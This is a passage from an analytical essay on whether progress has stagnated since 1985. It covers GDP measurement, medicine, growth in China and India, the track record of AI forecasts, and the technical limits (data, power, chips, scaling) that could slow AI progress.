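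If the smartphone is only a refinement because it combined old inventions and made them cheap, then most of the plumbing of Gordon's special century was only a refinement too. The Romans had piped water, and an English courtier built a flush toilet in the 1590s. Plumbing changed American life because nearly everyone got it, and by the same standard the spread of the smartphone to billions of people is also a major change.

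The argument about the physical world is stronger. Fisher and Severini report that some economists trace part of the productivity slowdown to bottlenecks. An industry that improves slowly holds back every industry that needs its products, even those that are improving quickly. An architect with excellent software still has to wait for a building permit, a crane and a crew. The slowdown doesn't seem to come from a lack of research effort. According to the Federal Reserve, research and development spending was about 2.6% of American GDP in 1985 and 2.5% in 2015. Steady spending alongside slower productivity growth suggests that new ideas have become harder to find.

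### Benefits that GDP leaves out

A common reply is that progress continued but the statistics didn't measure it. GDP measures what people and companies pay for. When a free map on a phone replaces a paper atlas, GDP can fall even though the traveller is better off.

In a 2019 paper, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to estimate how much online services are worth to the people who use them. They asked large samples of people whether they would give up a service for a set period in return for a sum of money, and varied the sum. For Facebook, they paid some participants who agreed to stop using it. In 2017 the median American in their survey wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year, $8,400 to give up email and $3,600 to give up digital maps.

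These three sums come to almost $30,000, about half of American GDP per head in that year. Adding all of it to national income would be a mistake. Most of the choices were hypothetical. The values also don't simply add up, because a person who lost only search engines could still get by with email and maps, while losing all three would be much worse. And the sums measure how much people would hate to lose a service they have organised their lives around, when they might well have paid far less to get it in the first place. But even a tenth of this amount would be a substantial benefit that GDP mostly leaves out.

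Gordon responds with the good point that GDP left out even more in the past. It never included the full value of clean water, electric light in place of a smoky lamp, or a child who survived infancy. The unmeasured benefits since 1985 would have to exceed those earlier ones by enough to make up for the slower growth in measured GDP.

In a 2017 paper, the economist Chad Syverson tested whether free digital goods were hiding growth from the statistics. He calculated that if American productivity had kept growing after 2004 as it had in the decade before, output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher. Even the largest estimate he could find of the internet's unmeasured benefit would fill only about a third of that gap. He also found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no larger where people used digital technology more. If free digital goods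 were hiding the growth, the countries that used them most should have had the largest apparent slowdown. Bad measurement is therefore unlikely to explain most of the slowdown after 2004, although the free services may still be valuable.

Quality improvements cause a similar problem. When a television costs the same as last year's but has a better picture, statisticians have to estimate how much the buyer has gained. In 1996 a commission of economists that included Gordon concluded that the American consumer price index was overstating inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, mostly because it missed better products and cheaper ways of shopping. If the same error applied in full to GDP since 1985, real growth per head would have been 2.8% a year instead of 1.7%, and output per head would have tripled. That is an upper limit, because statisticians have since corrected part of the error.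 The same correction would also raise growth in 1947–85 from 2.3% to 3.4%, so 2025 would look less like 1985, but growth would still have been slower after 1985 than before.

Official figures can also overstate growth. Statisticians value much of what governments, schools and hospitals do at what it costs to provide, because it has no market price. Cowen pointed out that if a country spends more on schools and the pupils learn no more, GDP still rises.

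### Medicine

Medicine is the hardest field to fit into the stagnation scenario, because it has improved greatly since 1985 but improved even more before then. deBoer uses infant mortality as his main example. Of every 1,000 American babies, about 100 died before their first birthday in 1900, 30 in 1950 and 20 in 1970. The rate is now a little under 6. He puts it at less than 10 in 1981, the year he was born, but the official rate that year was about 12, so it has halved in his lifetime. He is still right that nearly all of the absolute improvement came earlier, since the rate fell by 88 per 1,000 between 1900 and 1981 and by about 6 after that. It also fell by a larger percentage from 1945 to 1985 (about 72%) than it has since (48%).

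Health improved more for adults than for babies. The age-adjusted American death rate from heart disease has more than halved since 1985, partly because of statins, better emergency treatment and less smoking. The death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since its peak in 1991. In 1985 doctors had no effective treatment for HIV, and the infection was usually fatal. Drug combinations introduced in the mid-1990s now give many patients a nearly normal lifespan. A few months of tablets can cure most people with hepatitis C, which doctors could not identify in 1985.

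These changes can matter more to an individual patient than anything Gordon lists, but they matter less to the average lifespan. American life expectancy rose about nine years between 1945 and 1985 and only about four between 1985 and 2024. Saving young people raises the average most, and by 1985 doctors had already saved most of the children they could. Drug overdoses and obesity, which are not failures of medical invention, also offset part of the progress.

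### China and India

Cowen, Gordon and deBoer write mainly about the United States. In China, real GDP per head rose close to twentyfold between 1985 and 2024, or about 8% a year. In India it rose about fivefold, or more than 4% a year. Both rates are far above the 3% case, and the two countries together had more than a third of the world's population throughout the period.

The changes were physical as well as digital. The share of Chinese people living in cities rose from about a quarter in 1985 to about two-thirds in 2025. China had no high-speed railway in 1985 and more than 45,000 kilometres of it by 2025. In India, life expectancy rose from the mid-fifties to about 72, and nearly every household now has electricity.

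The fall in extreme poverty happened largely in Asia for the same reason. In 1985, more than 40% of the world's population, or about 2 billion people, lived in extreme poverty. In 2025, about 800 million did, by the World Bank's current line of $3 a day, although the world's population had grown by more than 3 billion.

Gordon could reply that most of this was catching up. China and India built power stations, water pipes and apartment blocks that rich countries had invented long before, and a poor country can copy in 30 years what took the inventors a century. This is a fair defence of his argument, which is about invention in the leading economy, though China is catching up less than it used to, since its companies now lead the world in making batteries and solar panels. But the reply doesn't justify describing 2025 as 1985 with better gadgets, because that description is about how people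 live. A first tap, refrigerator and hospital change a family's life even if Americans had them in 1950.

### Where the description fits

Passenger transport in rich countries comes closest to the stagnation scenario. In 1985 Concorde took passengers from London to New York at twice the speed of sound. It retired in 2003 without a successor, so the fastest airliner of 2025 was slower than the fastest of 1985. About one in five new cars sold worldwide in 2024 was electric, which matters a great deal for oil companies and the climate but doesn't get people through traffic any faster.

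Construction fits the description almost as well. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson estimated that value added per worker in American construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. New houses are larger than they were in 1985, and nearly all now have air conditioning, but builders still put up most of them on site from timber, much as they did then.

Energy is a mixed case. American homes still get electricity through the same kind of grid as in 1985, and most still burn fuel for heat. But the price of solar panels has fallen by more than 95% since then, which turned solar from an expensive niche technology into one of the cheapest sources of electricity. This is the clearest exception to deBoer's claim that only computing still develops rapidly. Solar cells and batteries are physical products, and they improved largely because factories made them in huge numbers.

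The description is wrong for communications and nearly all office work. A journalist in 1985 used a typewriter or simple word processor, a desk telephone, and a library that closed in the evening. AI changed more than any of these, but by 2025 it had changed what people could do at a desk much more than what happened in kitchens and on building sites.

Economic growth, the test on which deBoer says he would change his mind, shows little sign of a break with the past. In the third quarter of 2026, American GDP per head was 1.8% higher than a year earlier, very close to its average growth since 1985, according to FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026). Output per hour looks better, with trend growth of 2.5% a year, up from less than 2% in 2009–19, according to the Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026). If that lasts, it will rival the computer boom of 1997–2005, though not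 the two decades after the Second World War. New technologies often take years to affect productivity.

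## What do failed forecasts say about the next ones?

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and it has not arrived by any of the predicted dates so far. This poor record is only weak evidence of a coming stall, although sceptics often argue that because the experts were wrong before, they are probably wrong now. Failed forecasts are almost as likely if AI is heading for a breakthrough as if it is heading for a stall, and sceptics have made bad forecasts too.

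### The first forecasts

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". That second prediction is still the standard example of AI hype, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes it as a reason for caution about any forecast.

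Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these early predictions to their original sources in a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on AI risk. He found that Simon went on to list jobs in which people would keep an advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so it is unclear whether Simon meant a machine that matched people at everything. His forecast was still badly wrong, because the computers of 1980 couldn't do most office work either.

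Good's forecasts were more explicit. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Over those 11 years, his central date moved 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994.

Some famous predictions from this period may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

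Other researchers were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that efficient machines for tasks such as recognising patterns might require a new type of computer, which could be very hard to invent. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first two groups were wrong, but the third and largest was not. Most early papers on AI gave no date at all, so the famous predictions probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

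### How disappointment became funding cuts

A few government agencies paid for most early AI research, so one unfavourable review could end a whole line of work. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text or was likely to soon, and the government then cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing.

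The British government's research council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI research, and he delivered his report in 1973. One of his main criticisms was that AI programs solved toy problems but failed on realistic ones because of a "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at every step, it faces 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and 10²⁰ after twenty. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. After the report, the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

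The US Congress pressed the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, to pay for military applications instead of basic research, and DARPA cut its spending on AI. Historians disagree about how severe this first AI winter was. According to Muehlhauser, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications sustained overall funding.

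The next boom was in expert systems, the rule-based programs that companies bought in the 1980s. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Before anyone knew whether the project would succeed, American companies set up a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after Lighthill's report.

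Muehlhauser concluded that the hype of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow, commercially useful programs, while the hype of 1956–73 was about general intelligence. He found only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power. The failure of the 1980s boom is therefore poor evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because hardly anyone was making them. Some researchers also anticipated the downturn and introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel discussion, near the peak of the boom, to warn colleagues what would happen if expectations stayed so high.

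The collapse began in 1987 with the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for AI programs. By then, ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less. Many companies also found that expert systems cost too much to maintain. DARPA cut AI funding again, and suppliers went out of business. Japan ended the main phase of the Fifth Generation project in 1992 after spending about $400 million. Its engineers had built working parallel computers, but not machines that could converse and reason like people. Cheaper commercial chips had also caught up with their hardware.

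In both winters, funders reacted to real technical failures, but they were poor judges of what would work later. Neural networks lost almost all their support after 1969 and are now the basis of every leading AI system. A loss of funding shows that a method has disappointed its funders, but the method may still succeed.

### Counting the predictions

Famous mistakes are easy to collect, so a fair test needs a larger sample. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

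The experts often disagreed by 50 years or more. Experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away in 21 of 62 predictions (34%), and non-experts did so in 13 of 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise improved predictions, and called for much wider uncertainty about any date.

A test of past forecasts did not support the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 had chosen a date within five years of their own expected death.

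Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. People become good at judgements they make repeatedly with quick feedback, but someone who predicts human-level AI may make the forecast once and wait decades for the result. They also distinguished "grind", which is progress through known kinds of work and more money, from "insight", which requires an idea nobody has had yet. People can forecast grind fairly well, but the date of an insight is much harder to guess. Many forecasters assumed that AI would arrive when computers became fast enough. That would make it a matter of grind, but they didn't show that no new insight was necessary.

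Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from the same research as the database and found that 46 came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011–12. Many of these people had influenced one another or answered the same questions, so the collection contains far fewer than 65 independent opinions.

Later surveys do not support the joke that AI is always twenty years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that forecasts moved later after 2016, with most survey averages falling between 2040 and 2070. Forecasts then moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes two large surveys of AI researchers, from 2022 and 2023. The median date for machines that outperform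 people at every task moved from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second, so the expected wait fell from 38 years to 24. Forecasts that can move 13 years in one year deserve little confidence, whether they move earlier or later.

### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's record matters more than most because he has kept the same date, 2029, for human-level AI. He has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. Of 147 predictions, he counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded several well-known futurists, checked a list that an article had cited in support of this claim and rated 7% of the predictions accurate.

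Other graders' results fell between these two. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as a case study. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong judged fewer than half of the book's predictions for 2009 to be true or mostly true. When he repeated the exercise for 2019, volunteers judged more than half of the predictions to be false. Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions did worse than his ten-year ones, as most forecasters' would.

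Graders can disagree this much because they have to decide what a prediction means. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. A generous grader might give him partial credit because dictation software existed in 2009, while a strict one would mark the prediction false because most people still typed. Results also depend on how a grader divides a long passage into predictions and whether a prediction that missed its date by two years counts. Kurzweil had an interest in his own score, but a strict outsider can also be unfair by giving no credit for a forecast that was nearly right.

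Luu's criticism of Kurzweil's method is more useful than the percentage. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and that within a decade it would grow by more than a year every year, so a person's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. Life expectancy was actually growing by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and Luu found that the long-run trend was roughly straight or slowing. In 2016 Kurzweil expected the same milestone by 2029, so in 15 years his predicted date had moved 18 years later.

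Luu concluded that Kurzweil expected exponential growth almost everywhere and exaggerated the evidence to fit. Kurzweil was more accurate about computers, whose speed per dollar did keep growing exponentially, though not at the ever-increasing rate he forecast. His record is therefore a better reason to doubt his predictions about medicine than those about computing.

The other futurists Luu graded also had poor records. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and Patrick Dixon at 10%, although he thought Dixon was much better than the rest at seeing the big picture. He gave the programmer Steve Yegge 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but he chose them because he remembered them doing well. Caplan's predictions were also very conservative, and most were bets against other people's bad predictions. Luu found that the more accurate forecasters knew their subject deeply and learned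 from earlier mistakes, while the worst applied one big idea to everything.

### Forecasts of a wall

Sceptics' forecasts have failed too, especially since 2022. In March of that year the psychologist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and GPT-4 four months after that. Late in 2024 several news organisations reported that larger models were bringing smaller improvements than their developers had hoped. Within weeks OpenAI announced o3, which improved sharply on earlier models in mathematics and programming by using more computation on each answer.

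Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that AI has so far passed every predicted plateau. They looked for tests that people had repeated with newer models. The top result on MLE-bench, which enters AI systems in machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% sixteen months later. On the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, which asks AI systems to reproduce published research, the record rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% for a late-2025 model. They conclude that a failed test is evidence about one model on one date, and only weak evidence about the next model.

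This is a good rule, but the evidence for it may be selective, because researchers have more reason to repeat a test when they expect a better result. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later scores for several of the tests they discuss. They also accept that a plateau could still come.

Sceptics have done better with narrower claims, which could be right even if AI as a whole kept improving. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI methods of the time and was largely right about why they would fail, which impressed Muehlhauser. In March 2024 Marcus correctly predicted that developers would release several models at about the level of GPT-4 that year but no GPT-5, and that they would not find a robust cure for made-up answers.

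Professional forecasters have also been too cautious. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best score to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent records on other subjects gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. The institute's newer panel of AI experts also underestimated AI performance on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming-contest problems.

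One wrong assumption can make a careful forecast wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would become transformative by comparing the computation available for training with several estimates of how much would be needed, based on the brain and evolution. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and hardware prices, but she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by less than 4, while 200% a year multiplies it by 243. Her model therefore predicted transformative AI too late.

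Enthusiasts kept making the opposite mistake. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a forecast that the online collection *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, but none did. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof concerning one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, but mathematicians had not finished checking it when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote. If the proof holds up, the forecast was wrong by less than a year.

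### Two recent scorecards

In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than". In his reviews, collected in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he concludes that his predictions held up well but that he was "a little too optimistic" overall. He expected electric cars to reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 they had less than 8.5%. He expected driverless taxis in 50 large American cities no earlier than 2028. In 2025 Waymo operated in five and planned to reach ten in 2026.

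A "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right, because it comes true even if the event never happens. Brooks also had to interpret his own prediction that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts it as a success because of large language models, although he had not foreseen what form the next big thing would take. But language models are a kind of deep learning, so a stricter grader could call the prediction a miss.

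Brooks has a good explanation for why so many forecasts are too early. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Even software usually needs another twenty or more to spread widely, and a technology needs over fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. People see progress in the laboratory and expect the same speed everywhere else. His forecasting record supports the claim that physical machines and economies change slowly, but it gives much less support to the claim that AI capabilities will stall, because most of his predictions weren't about that.

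AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, is at the other extreme. In it, AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress on the quantifiable measures was running at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, progress the scenario expects in 12 months would take about 18.

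| Measure | AI 2027's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined their results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first to keep it from dominating. If every prediction counts equally, the average is 75% and the median 84%. Progress on time horizons comes out at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because their original graph contained an error. Some measures have since caught up. A few months later, Lifland wrote in comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts that company valuations were about on schedule and that revenue was further ahead.

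AI 2027 is one of the fastest detailed scenarios published, so progress at two-thirds of its pace is far from a stall. Its final rise to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 when adjusted for that pace and for slower growth in computing power and staff.

Kokotajlo also made forecasts in 2021, when he described what he expected from AI in each year up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged him right about nearly everything. Two of the exceptions, American restrictions on chip exports to China and AI's success at the board game Diplomacy, happened sooner than he expected. This is impressive, but many people made forecasts in 2021, and readers tend to remember one that came true.

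### From "wrong before" to "wrong now"

How much should all these broken promises raise the probability of a stall? The likelihood ratio gives a way to answer. It measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | stall) / P(observation | breakthrough)

The vertical bar means "given". Converting the initial probability of a stall into odds and multiplying by the ratio gives the updated odds. If the ratio is 1, even a striking observation leaves the odds unchanged.

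Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world is heading for either a stall or a breakthrough, and that a stall has a 20% probability. Suppose also that we would see as many broken promises from AI companies and researchers as we have with probability 0.9 if a stall is coming and 0.8 if a breakthrough is. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which raises the odds of a stall from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.281. The probability of a stall is then 0.281 / 1.281, or about 22%, only two percentage points higher than before we counted the whole history of broken promises.

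The result depends on the 0.8. Someone who thinks broken promises are unusual before a breakthrough might choose 0.3 instead, which would raise the ratio to 3 and the probability of a stall to 43%. But the history of technology favours a high number. In December 1903, Samuel Langley's government-funded flying machine fell into the Potomac River for the second time, and nine days later the Wright brothers flew. Simon's chess forecast had failed by 1967, but a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Inventors and investors make early promises whenever a goal looks valuable, so failed promises precede most successful technologies.

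AI's failed forecasts are far from independent, so counting each one separately would overstate the evidence. The researchers of the 1960s shared the same methods and the same slow computers, and the futurists of the 1990s read one another's work. Ten independent failures, each with a ratio of 1.125, would raise the probability from 20% to about 45%, but these failures should raise it by less.

The sceptics' mistakes are also only weak evidence against a future stall. Even if AI does stall one day, every earlier announcement that it had hit a wall will have been wrong. Suppose a run of false alarms has probability 0.8 if AI is heading for a stall and 0.9 if it is heading for a breakthrough. An initial 20% estimate of the chance of a stall then falls only to about 18%.

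We can learn more from why past forecasts failed than from how many did. Minsky said in 1961 that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times as fast as that computer. If early AI failed mainly because computers were too slow, we can infer little from its failure about AI today. If it failed because researchers mistook success on simple problems for a first step towards general intelligence, researchers could be making the same mistake now. Commercial success wouldn't rule this out, since expert systems made money before they disappointed their buyers.

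### What the record justifies

The strongest lesson is to use wider ranges. Good's 1959 range covered 17 years and missed completely. Sarma and colleagues report that the wording of a question alone can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of human-level AI stays the same. A forecast with a margin of only a few years is therefore more precise than the method can support. But a range can also be too wide to guide decisions. The AI pioneer John McCarthy gave an honest but unhelpful estimate in 1977 when he said the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years".

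The record also gives reason to distrust people who benefit from their own forecasts. A company raising money gains from predicting short timelines, and a professional sceptic gains readers by announcing failures. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. They also point out that very few forecasts about human-level AI have been resolved, so nobody has a long record of accuracy in making them.

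Forecasters who grade themselves deserve some of the same distrust, though their grades can be unflattering. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts for 2018 to 2025. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a result that made their own scenario look too fast. These scores are useful because readers can check each prediction against what happened.

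Forecasters' record differs by subject. They have often been too optimistic about robots, transport and how quickly people adopt new technology, but since 2021 they have often been too pessimistic about AI's performance on mathematics and programming tests. The same people can err in both directions. In a 2025 survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, participants expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the actual score was 81%, but the leading AI companies earned about twice as much as the participants had predicted.

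## Which technical limits could stop AI progress?

No technical limit that researchers have proposed looks certain to stop AI progress before 2030. Shortages of text, electricity or chips would most likely only slow it. For progress to stall for good, either today's methods would have to stop yielding improvements with nobody finding better ones, or research would have to get harder faster than companies can add researchers. AI systems now do part of that research, which makes the outcome much harder to predict.

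### Diminishing returns to scale

Developers begin by training a language model to predict text. The model processes a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually followed. The error is 2.3 if p was 10% and zero if p was 100%. Researchers average this error over many tokens.

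A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that links the average error to the computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that go into training. The best-known early example comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes. When neither the data nor the size of the model held it back, the error L depended on the computation C like this:

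L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. Ten times as much computation reduces the error by only 11%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation that goes into notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes about nine years.

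In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for a language model's prediction error that includes a minimum above zero. Some error remains however good the model is, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. In their fit, the error above this minimum falls roughly as C^(−0.15), where C is the amount of computation used in training, so halving that excess error takes about a hundred times as much computation.

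A large gain in ability can lower a model's average error only slightly. Suppose one token in a thousand is a digit that a reader could only get by doing a calculation. A model that can't calculate gives each of the ten digits a 10% chance, so its error on that token is 2.3. Once it learns to calculate, that error drops to almost zero, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0023. If the average was 2, that is an improvement of about 0.1%.

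Small improvements in accuracy per step matter more in longer tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps it has an even chance of completing without a mistake from 69 to 693.

AI ability has so far risen steadily with computation. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that each tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points, and that this gain has stayed roughly constant over many orders of magnitude. Diminishing returns therefore don't cause a stall by themselves, but steady progress requires inputs that multiply every year, and those inputs could run short.

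### Text

Text is probably the input closest to running out. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's *What Will AI Look Like in 2030?* (2025) puts the date at about 2027.

Models can write new text, but training on that text without selection makes the next model worse, because each round repeats earlier mistakes and loses rare material. Selection helps a lot where a computer can check the result. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of mathematics, where a model can produce a huge number of problems and solutions, and developers keep only the ones that check out. Models can also learn by practicing in simulated environments, as AlphaZero did when it mastered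 chess in four hours by playing against itself.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, concludes that a shortage of data could slow AI progress rather than stop it, because more computation can produce more data. This argument is convincing for mathematics and programming, but much less so for subjects where answers are hard to check.

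### Electricity, chips and memory

The largest AI data centres need about a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. In August 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest single training run would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The International Energy Agency expected data centres of all kinds to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, twice as much as in 2024 but just under 3% of the world's electricity.

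The world can generate that much, but getting it to the right place in time is difficult. New transmission lines take years to build, and the makers of gas turbines and transformers have long backlogs. The agency thought about a fifth of planned data centre projects were at risk of delay. Developers can avoid some of the wait by building their own gas plants or solar farms, or by spreading a training run across several sites. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that electricity need not stop the growth of training runs before 2030.

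Chips may set a firmer limit on the pace of progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the total capacity of the world's AI chips has been growing about 3.3 times a year, slower than the four to five times a year for training runs. If both trends continued for five years, the largest run would use nearly five times its present share of that capacity. Growth in training runs will eventually have to slow to match growth in the chip supply.

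Memory became scarce in late 2025. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor, and each gigabyte takes about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory. By December 2025, the manufacturer Micron had sold its entire 2026 supply and expected the market to stay tight beyond that year. New factories take two or three years to build, so the shortage was unlikely to ease much before 2027 or 2028. According to Genewein and colleagues, processors in large systems also spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another as models grow, so doubling the number of chips less than doubles the useful work.

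If spending on hardware stopped growing, progress on the Epoch index would slow from about 16 points a year to about 10 rather than stall. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. Together they multiply "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for better algorithms, by about 11 each year. Without the growth in spending, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 4.5 each year.

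This calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the measured gains in efficiency depend on scale, so the biggest models gain much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T² until training computation grows. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation for the dependence on scale. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept growing, and with fixed hardware they might find other improvements.

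In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assumed that progress in algorithms depends on growth in computation, then applied OpenAI's projections, in which that growth slows. Under these assumptions, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend suggests.

### Tasks that nobody can check

Much recent AI progress comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A computer can score a chess game, a formal proof or a program that has to pass a set of tests, but it can't reliably score a business strategy or a choice of research topic, whose results may take years to appear.

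Reinforcement learning also extracts little information from long tasks. A model trained to predict text learns something from every token. But as the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025, a model that works for hours and is graded only "pass" or "fail" gets at most one bit of information from all that computation. Training therefore becomes less efficient as tasks get longer.

Part of the recent gain may also be a one-time boost. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it tenfold by making the whole budget 9% larger. Once it takes up half, another tenfold increase requires a budget more than five times as large. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

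It is still uncertain whether skills learned on tasks with checkable answers carry over to other work. OpenAI relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train o3, which did very well on difficult medical diagnoses in 2025. That looks like a skill carrying over, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training data for outsiders to be sure.

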